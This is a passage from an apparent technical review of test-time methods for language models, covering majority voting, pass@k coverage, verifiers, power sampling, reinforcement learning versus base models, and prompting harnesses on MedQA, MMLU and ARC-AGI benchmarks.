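
| Model | GSM8K, greedy decoding | GSM8K, vote of 40 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 |
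| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 |

The greedy scores differ by up to three points from the scores Wei and colleagues got with the same examples, which shows roughly how far apart two careful measurements of one model can be.

Cobbe and colleagues had held the record of 55% with their fine-tuned GPT-3 and its verifier. With voting, PaLM beat that record by 19 points and code-davinci-002 by 23, using eight examples and no further training. Voting doesn't explain the whole gain, because the models also differed. LaMDA and the older GPT-3 version stayed below 30% even with voting, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-3 scored about 35% without its verifier.

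Voting also worked when the prompt contained no examples. With only "Let's think step by step" added to the question, voting raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 43.0% to 69.2%, more than 56 points above its score on the bare question. Later in 2022, Google's Minerva used the same kind of vote to reach 50.3% on MATH.

Gains outside mathematics were mostly smaller. PaLM went from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA. On some tasks where written steps had lowered PaLM's accuracy, voting raised it above the level reached without steps. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% without steps, 81.0% with steps and 88.4% with steps and voting.

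Majority voting seems to benefit mainly from variety in the reasoning. Voting over greedy answers from 40 orderings of the prompt's examples raised LaMDA's GSM8K score from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 samples from one prompt reached 27.7%.

Each additional sample usually adds less than the one before. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, UL2 scored 19.7% with one sample, 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with 40. The standard deviation was about two points for the scores with fewer samples. The single sample did worse than greedy decoding, which scored 23.6%, so the first few votes only made up for the randomness of sampling. On MultiArith, UL2 kept improving, from 12.3% with ten samples to 15.0% with 40. Wang and colleagues concluded that accuracy levels off quickly in most cases and suggested starting with five or ten samples.

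### When the vote finds the right answer

Two invented questions show when voting helps. On question A, each sample has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 10% chance of giving each of six wrong answers. On question B, the chances are 30% for the right answer, 40% for one wrong answer, and 10% for each of three others. The table gives the probability that the vote picks the right answer, with ties broken at random.

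| Samples | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 60% | 33% |
| 10 | 76% | 32% |
| 20 | 92% | 29% |
| 40 | 99% | 22% |

On question A, 40 samples contain about 16 votes for the right answer and about four for each wrong one. A wrong answer very rarely gets more votes than the right one, so the majority vote is nearly always right even though most samples are wrong. Accuracy rises more slowly as samples are added. Going from one sample to five adds 20 points, and going from 20 to 40 adds seven.

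On question B, the right answer gets about 12 votes out of 40 and the most common wrong answer gets about 16. Accuracy rises slightly at first, because a small vote filters out the three rare answers. With more samples, it falls toward zero, because voting makes the model choose the wrong answer more consistently.

For voting to converge on the right answer, that answer must be more probable than each wrong answer, as *Slim-SC* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) states. On question A, 40% is enough. On a question with four options, anything above 25% can be enough if the model spreads its errors evenly. People often explain voting with a stricter condition. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics contest for AI systems, uses the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which says that a majority of independent voters converges on the right answer if each voter is right more than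 half the time. That condition is sufficient, but it is necessary only when there are two possible answers, as in a jury's verdict, because a right answer below 50% then has a rival above 50%.

As the number of samples grows, the majority-vote score on a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most probable one. PaLM's 74.4% on GSM8K is therefore a rough estimate of that share, and it can't be derived from the 56.5% that greedy decoding gave.

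### Limits

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. Two proofs or essays are almost never identical, so each would receive one vote. Wang and colleagues noted that the method could extend to open text, given a good way to decide whether two texts agree. Even with numbers, a program that treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers will split the vote.

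Output grows in proportion to the number of samples, so 40 samples take about 40 times as much output as one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much extra training would produce the same gain. Under a fixed time limit, more samples can also lower the score. In the contest that *Model Capability Dominates* covers, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 31 points with eight attempts but 26 with 32, as the time for each attempt shrank.

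A vote also can't repair a systematic error, meaning a mistake that the model makes in most of its attempts. The same report expresses the problem as an effective number of votes:

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

*N* is the number of attempts and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *ρ* = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and adding more attempts can never raise this above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The researchers tried to lower the correlation by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, but this did not help.

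Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often real questions behave like question B. He drew 64 samples per question from two small models without a reasoning mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond, which are graduate-level science questions with four options each. For each question he compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample vote. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet it raised the average score from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

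Both findings can be true because the gains are larger than the losses. On a hard question, the model may be right in 15% of its samples, so voting can lower its accuracy by at most 15 points. On a question where the right answer narrowly leads with 35%, voting can add up to 65 points. An average gain therefore does not guarantee a gain on any particular question. Llama's 27.3% is also barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its results are better evidence about voting on guesses than about voting on reasoning.

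Agreement among samples does not reliably show whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues found on GSM8K that the more samples agreed, the more often the answer was right, and they suggested that low agreement could show when a model is unsure. But on the GPQA questions where samples agreed most, Bahuguna found that the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

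Very small models gain little from a small vote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested two models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH problems, each at full precision and compressed to 4 bits per weight. A vote of five samples replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the problems. In seven of the eight settings, voting corrected more answers than it spoiled. In the eighth, a compressed Qwen model on MATH, accuracy fell from 12.5% with greedy decoding to 9.5% with voting. That is a difference of six problems out of 200 in a single run, so it could be chance. In 80% to 90% of the harmful votes, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. In many of those cases the right answer was among the samples but was not chosen, as happens when a model's answers vary widely and the vote is small.

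### Voting on reasoning models

Majority voting might add little to reasoning models, because they already write thousands of tokens before they answer and often check their own work. Hong and colleagues compared one greedy chain with a vote on two such models, R1-Distill and QwQ. R1-Distill is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ is Qwen's own 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

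| Model | Benchmark | One chain | Vote | Tokens per question, one chain | Tokens per question, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | GPQA Diamond | 58.8% | 63.0% | 7,000 | 421,000 |
| R1-Distill | AIME 2024 | 67.8% | 82.2% | 10,000 | 618,000 |
| R1-Distill | AQuA | 89.8% | 90.6% | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| QwQ | GPQA Diamond | 64.4% | 66.8% | 8,000 | 119,000 |
| QwQ | AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 13,000 | 105,000 |
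| QwQ | AQuA | 90.6% | 91.5% | 3,000 | 24,000 |

Voting still helped in every row, by 14 points in the best case and by about one point on the easy benchmark. The AIME figures are the least certain, because one year's competition has only 30 problems and R1-Distill's single-chain score varied by almost ten points between runs. The researchers also searched for the best number of chains for each model and benchmark, which favours voting. On GPQA with 64 chains, the right answer appeared among R1-Distill's samples for 91.9% of questions but won the vote for only 63.6%. With four options, 64 random guesses would nearly always include the right one, so the gap overstates how much a verifier could improve the score.

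Reasoning models usually differ from older models in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, instead tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. For both models and on all five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, this probability rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. When a reasoning model is wrong, it is thus more likely to repeat one particular mistake, so voting should help less.

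The raw scores seem to confirm this. Althoubi also tested models from other families, and on the MATH subset a vote of eight added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models started at about 95% and had much less room to improve, and the vote removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models also had far fewer questions on which most samples were wrong, about 14% on average instead of 37%. Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel. He also tried weighting answers by various measures of confidence, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighting that Wang and colleagues tried in 2022 had not improved on a plain vote either.

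When a model already scores near the top of a benchmark, extra samples add few points and use much more compute. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH problems with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, and called such heavy sampling wasteful. Fifteen samples did remove four fifths of the errors made with one, though this was only a handful of problems. The study is small, and it used a second model to choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so it is only indirect evidence about voting.

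Recent researchers still measure new results on hard problems against majority voting. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses a vote of 16 samples as its baseline for open reasoning models on 150 competition problems from 2025 and 2026. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) reports that majority voting still stops improving after relatively few samples on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

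## Selecting from many samples, and what base models can already solve

Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, even if the right one turns up often. A tester with a better way of choosing could still submit the right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) splits repeated sampling into two parts. Coverage, often called pass@*k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* samples is correct. Precision is how reliably a tester can find a correct sample among the *k*.

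### Coverage

Suppose a model solves a particular problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. Nothing carries over from one sample to the next, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the probability of at least one success is

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Samples | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
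| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An even chance of at least one correct sample takes about 0.7/*p* samples, or 69 samples at *p* = 1%.

The coverage of a benchmark is the average of this quantity over its problems. It depends on how *p* varies between problems, which the usual score does not show. For example, two models could both score 10% with one attempt per problem, the first because it has a 10% chance on every problem, and the second because it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. With 50 samples per problem, the first would cover 99.5% of the benchmark and the second would still cover 10%.

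Nobody can observe *p* directly. Researchers draw *N* samples per problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random *k* of the *N* would include at least one of them:

pass@*k* = 1 − binom(*N* − *c*, *k*) / binom(*N*, *k*)

Here binom(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one correct sample among 100, pass@10 is 10%. If none of 10,000 samples is correct, the estimate is zero for every *k* up to 10,000. But a problem with *p* = 0.01% would produce that result more than a third of the time, so an estimate of zero does not mean the model can't solve the problem.

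### A verifier that picks the answer

Cobbe and colleagues built the first well-known selector for GSM8K in 2021, before chain-of-thought prompting became common. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the GSM8K training problems.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right.
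3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict from a problem and a solution how likely the solution was to be correct.
4. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions, and they submitted the one to which the verifier gave the highest score.

A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that gave one answer. Cobbe and colleagues therefore estimated that the gain was equivalent to making the model about 30 times larger. With too few training problems, the verifier did not help.

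They fine-tuned the generator for only two passes through the data. With more passes, its accuracy on a single guess kept rising, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell sharply. This happened because the model became overconfident and its solutions grew more alike.

A large generator with a small verifier worked much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This suggests that most of the ability was in the generator, and Cobbe and colleagues thought that the verifier might be relying on fairly crude cues. Performance improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among several of the top-scoring solutions helped. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five with 100 samples and about 30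 with 3,200.

The same approach still helped a good deal two years later. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in *TinyGSM* scored 68.2% on GSM8K by itself and 81.5% with a verifier trained on the original GSM8K training problems.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown and colleagues measured how far coverage can rise with more samples. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on 128 random problems each from GSM8K and MATH, on formal proofs, and on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real bugs in published software, they sampled up to 250 attempts per problem.

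| Model | Benchmark | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes up to 12 billion | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

Pythia-160M has about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3. On SWE-bench Lite, the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%, and DeepSeek's model beat that score by making repeated attempts. With the same software, five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of issues, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7%. The five attempts cost less than a third as much as one attempt by either.

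The logarithm of coverage was usually proportional to a power of *k*. For the Llama and Gemma models, each tenfold increase in samples raised coverage by roughly the same number of percentage points over a wide range of sample counts.

Precision did not keep up with coverage on the mathematics benchmarks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways to choose an answer without knowing the solution: taking a majority vote, picking the solution that a reward model (a model trained to rate responses) scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

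### When coverage counts as a capability

The 98.4% might look like a latent capability, but someone who needs the answer would have to find it among 10,000 candidates.

A guesser also has high coverage. On GPQA's four-option questions, someone who picks letters at random covers 25% with one guess, 94% with ten and 99% with 16. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random numbers in that range cover 23% of the problems with 256 guesses and 64% with 1,024. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which any model that gives every text some probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples. (Their title refers to the monkeys who eventually type any given text.)

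Brown and colleagues checked how much of the coverage was luck by hand-grading 105 chains of thought in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the official answer to a GSM8K problem. Over 90% reasoned correctly, including most of those on problems the model rarely got right. This is good evidence that a better verifier could raise the model's score. We can't infer much from it about Pythia-160M on MATH, where many answers are small whole numbers and 10,000 attempts allow many lucky hits. Pythia's zeros on CodeContests also suggest that luck contributed to its MATH coverage, since guessing a working program is nearly impossible. They attribute the zeros to a lack of code in Pythia's training data, which may also be true.

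One GSM8K problem in their sample had a wrong official answer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, but the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct did, and its mistake was counted as correct.

Coverage should therefore count as a capability only when a selector can identify a correct sample without being given the answer. A proof checker qualifies because it can verify each step of a formal proof without a reference proof. Llama-3-8B-Instruct with many samples and a proof checker did better than a single attempt by GPT-4o, and a mathematician could use the same combination of sampling and checking on an open problem.

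Software tests are a less clear case. On SWE-bench Lite and CodeContests, the tests that pick out a successful attempt are the same ones that grade it. A developer who already has such tests can get the 56%, but someone with a newly reported bug often has no test that would recognise the fix. The tests are also unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results, and that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had tests that rejected known correct solutions. (Agent tests that tell a model whether its attempt was right raise a similar problem.)

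For mathematics without a checker, coverage is only an upper bound on what selection could achieve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 41.4% with the selectors of 2024, so its latent capability with 10,000 samples lies between that and its coverage of 98.4%.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used the probability that the model itself gives to a complete solution as the selector, so they needed no second model. They worked mainly with base models, which are trained to predict text but have no further training to follow instructions or to reason.

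Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model writes the whole text *x*. Power sampling is meant to draw each text *x* with probability proportional to *p*(*x*)^*α*, where *α* is 4 in the main experiments. If one solution is twice as probable as another under the original model, it becomes 16 times as probable under the new distribution.

Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 also favours probable text, but it sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and leads to a single solution. Opening B has a probability of 60% and leads to three solutions with 20% each. Low-temperature sampling chooses B about 84% of the time, because it sharpens the probabilities of the openings, 40% and 60%. The power distribution gives A's solution about 84% of the time, because it sharpens the probabilities of complete solutions, 40%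 for A's and 20% for each of B's. Karan and Du argue that weighing complete solutions helps with reasoning, where a plausible first step can lead to a dead end.

Exact sampling from this distribution would require a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from 1953:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
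2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program replaces the old text *x* with the new text *x′* with probability min(1, [*p*(*x′*)^*α* · *q*(*x* | *x′*)] / [*p*(*x*)^*α* · *q*(*x′* | *x*)]). Here *q*(*x′* | *x*) is the probability that the rewriting step turns *x* into *x′*. The *q* terms correct for the fact that rewriting produces some texts more readily than others.
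4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The procedure never uses the correct answer, so it qualifies as a selector. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model writes a group of solutions to each training problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training raises the probability of those that scored above the group average. Karan and Du trained the same three models with GRPO on MATH training problems. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set, and HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks.

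| Model | Benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
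| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling brought the two Qwen models within four points of their GRPO versions. But much of that gain needs no new method. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points and takes no extra computation. Power sampling's lead over GRPO on HumanEval is less surprising given that GRPO had trained on mathematics, not code. The Phi results make a poor comparison because GRPO made that model worse at programming. On GPQA, one point is only about two questions.

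Power sampling generates many tokens that it then discards. Each rewrite covers on average half of the text so far, so with *M* rewrites per block, an answer of *T* tokens and blocks of *B* tokens, the method generates about *M* × *T*² / (4*B*) tokens in total. With ten rewrites, 192-token blocks and the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many tokens as one ordinary answer. The multiplier grows with answer length, and by the same formula it would be 40 for an answer of 3,072 tokens. Karan and Du estimate that running the method on a set of problems takes about as much computation as one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size. But a developer trains the model once, whereas power sampling needs extra computation for every question.

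#### The 2026 follow-ups

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) speeds up power sampling. Most of the tokens a model writes have little uncertainty, and the uncertain ones occur in a few clusters. The new version skips blocks with no uncertain tokens and starts its rewrites just before the uncertain ones. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original method in the same software. Its best scores were 75.8% on MATH500, 62.2% on HumanEval and 42.4% on GPQA, but Guo and colleagues picked the best of several settings after seeing the results. When they repeated the experiment eight times, only the MATH500 gain over power sampling was statistically significant.

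They also list the scores of three other 2026 methods that aim at the same target distribution. All five samplers, including the original, score between 74.2% and 75.8% on MATH500 with this model. The range is so narrow that the target distribution probably limits the scores, and sampling from it more accurately would add little.

Mi and Huang (2026), in *Sampling via Decision-Flow*, report much higher scores with the same model, 81.8% on MATH500 and 45.6% on GPQA, both above GRPO's. Their method has the model write three candidates for the next reasoning step, then three continuations of each, and three more of each of those, which gives 27 endings. It scores the endings and passes the scores back up the tree, so that a step rates highly if it tends to lead to good endings. Mi and Huang conclude that base models have substantial latent reasoning potential. However, GPT-4o, a much stronger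 model from OpenAI, judges the quality of the endings. It may recognise right answers that the 7-billion-parameter model could not have told from wrong ones, so the scores reflect both models' abilities. Having the small model judge its own endings would be a fairer test of its latent ability.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If sampling can nearly match reinforcement learning, perhaps the training mostly makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing the coverage of base models and their reinforcement-trained versions. The mathematics tests used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and other tests covered programming and problems with images.

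The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 samples. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while coverage at 256 samples steadily fell. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they fine-tuned their generator for too long.

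Lucky guesses could inflate these figures, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. The programming results, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, showed the same pattern. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked only two problems.

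Coverage can detect ability that training adds. DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate the solutions of its much larger DeepSeek-R1, and this version covered clearly more problems than the base model at every number of samples.

The coverage formula helps explain why ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with the hardest problems. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a training problem, and each has a 0.1% chance of being correct. All eight will fail 99.2% of the time. When they do, none is better than the group average, so the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO.

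Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems that the model failed to solve in 256 samples or solved only rarely. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, ordinary GRPO changed coverage at 256 samples by −0.5 points on average, and the new method raised it by 9.8 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed to solve a test problem, the newly trained model solved 226. It also failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded. (For three of the five models these counts do not match the percentages in the same paper, though the totals are close.)

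This result does not contradict Yue and colleagues, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, much as imitating DeepSeek-R1 does. The average of −0.5 points for ordinary GRPO combines very different results. Coverage on AIME 2025 rose from 12.2% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B, while coverage on MATH500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AIME figures rest on only 30 problems, and random guessing would cover 23% of them.

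ProRL, a 2025 project that Cai and colleagues cite, is a more direct challenge. Its researchers report that prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would eventually take a model past its base version.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model never to solve a problem. If the model has a 0.3% chance of success per attempt, it has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 3%, the model will almost always solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, though the base model could have solved it with a few hundred more. To show that training created the ability, researchers would have to sample the base model far more heavily and check that its rare successes were not guesses.

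For open models of up to 32 billion parameters, the evidence so far suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes it easier to get solutions the base model can already produce. The evidence is much weaker for the leading commercial models, because their developers train them for longer and mostly do not release the base versions needed to test this.

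## Prompts and harnesses written after a model's release

Besides sampling and voting on a model's outputs, people can change its input by writing a better prompt or harness. A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that supplies tools, keeps a record of earlier steps and selects the model's next input. Several teams have raised a released model's score this way, though in some of the cases below the scores before and after the change are not perfectly comparable.

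| Model and benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Time between | What changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MedQA | 81.4% | 90.2% | 8 months | Prompt and vote | 5 calls per question |
| GPT-4, MMLU | 86.4% | 90.1% | 9 months | Prompts and vote | About 31 calls per question |
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | About 50% | 1 month | Program search | About 8,000 programs per puzzle |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | Under 3 weeks | Repeated revision | About $31 per puzzle, up from $0.81 |
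| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | Weeks | Memory settings | A sixth of the output tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | Same day | Memory settings | $18,817 for the test, down from $26,098 |

The gains from 2023 to 2025 took many more calls to the model. In the two cases from 2026, the setup that scored better also cost less to run.

### GPT-4 and Gemini on MMLU

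OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported 86.4% on MMLU with five examples in the prompt. That was still the best published result in December, when Google introduced its Gemini models. In *Gemini* (2023), Google reported 90.04% for the largest, Gemini Ultra, which was the first model to pass the 89.8% estimated for human experts.

Google used a more elaborate method than OpenAI had. Gemini Ultra generated 32 chains of thought for each question, and Google submitted the most common answer if enough of them agreed on it. Otherwise, it submitted the model's greedy answer without any written steps. Google chose the required level of agreement on separate validation questions. The headline comparison, which Gemini Ultra led, used this method for Gemini Ultra but a single answer per question for GPT-4. When both models used the usual five examples and no written steps, Gemini Ultra scored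 83.7%, almost three points below GPT-4.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, replied within days. Its *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) describes applying Medprompt, a prompting method its researchers had developed for medical exams, to the whole of MMLU. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. The researchers then built Medprompt+, which also asks each question with a simple prompt and has GPT-4 choose the final answer, taking into account its confidence in each candidate. This version scored 90.10%, beating Gemini Ultra by 0.06 points, or fewer than ten questions. The work took "just a couple of days".

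The lead over Gemini means little, because Microsoft extended the method after two versions had fallen short of Gemini's score, and its post reports no check on held-out MMLU questions. The 3.7-point gain over GPT-4's release score is more solid, but some of it could come from newer weights rather than prompting. Microsoft's chart labels its model GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023, but gives it the same 86.4% that OpenAI had published for the original in March. Outsiders also couldn't have reproduced the 90.10% at the time, because OpenAI's public interface did not yet supply the token probabilities that Medprompt+ needs.

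On several other benchmarks, GPT-4 beat Gemini Ultra without special prompting. Microsoft reported that GPT-4 scored 68.4% on MATH with no examples, and Google had reported 53.2% for Gemini Ultra with four examples.

### The components of Medprompt

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tested Medprompt mainly on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 had scored 81.4% with five fixed examples. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine, held the record of 86.5% and used as many as 44 calls per question. GPT-4 with Medprompt reached 90.2% with five calls. The procedure has four steps:

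1. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought for every question in the benchmark's training set. The researchers discard any that end in a wrong answer.
2. For each test question, a program finds the five most similar training questions. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These five questions go into the prompt with their chains of thought.
3. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time.
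4. The program submits the most frequent answer.

GPT-4 tends to choose options in certain positions regardless of their content. Shuffling the options counters this bias and makes the five answers more varied.

| Component | Gain on MedQA |
|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | 2.2 points |
| Chains of thought written by GPT-4 | 3.4 points |
| Choosing examples similar to the question | About 1 point |
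| Vote over five answers with shuffled options | 2.2 points |

GPT-4 scored 86.9% with fixed examples and chains of thought it had written itself, but without a vote among several answers. The vote accounts for 2.2 of the 3.3 points between that score and 90.2%, though Nori and colleagues warn that each gain depends on the order in which they added the components. Increasing the number of examples to 20 and the number of answers to 11 added only 0.4 points.

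Chains of thought added 3.4 points, well above the average of 0.7 that Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics and logic. Many MedQA questions describe a patient and require several inferences, which may explain the difference. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with chains of thought that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, and did better with its own.

Newer models do not need most of these prompting techniques. According to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview with no special prompting largely outperformed the GPT-4 series with Medprompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt made o1-preview worse. Voting still helped but was expensive.

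### Program search on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for models. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best models' scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks.

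In June 2024, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a score of about 50% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule. Greenblatt's software ran the programs on the example pairs, asked GPT-4o to revise some that came close, and applied the best ones to the new grid. The 5% score comes from a different, hidden set of puzzles, on which his system later scored a little over 40%.

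Greenblatt's method had high coverage and a good selector, because the example pairs could be used to check which programs worked without revealing the answer. The result therefore counts as a latent capability of GPT-4o, though an expensive one.

Developers used similar loops on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, released in 2025. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by having the model propose a solution, check it and revise it repeatedly. The cost per puzzle rose nearly fortyfold. In January 2026 a system that Johan Land built mainly on GPT-5.2 scored about 73%, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.2 alone.

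### The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people, so it penalises blind trial and error.

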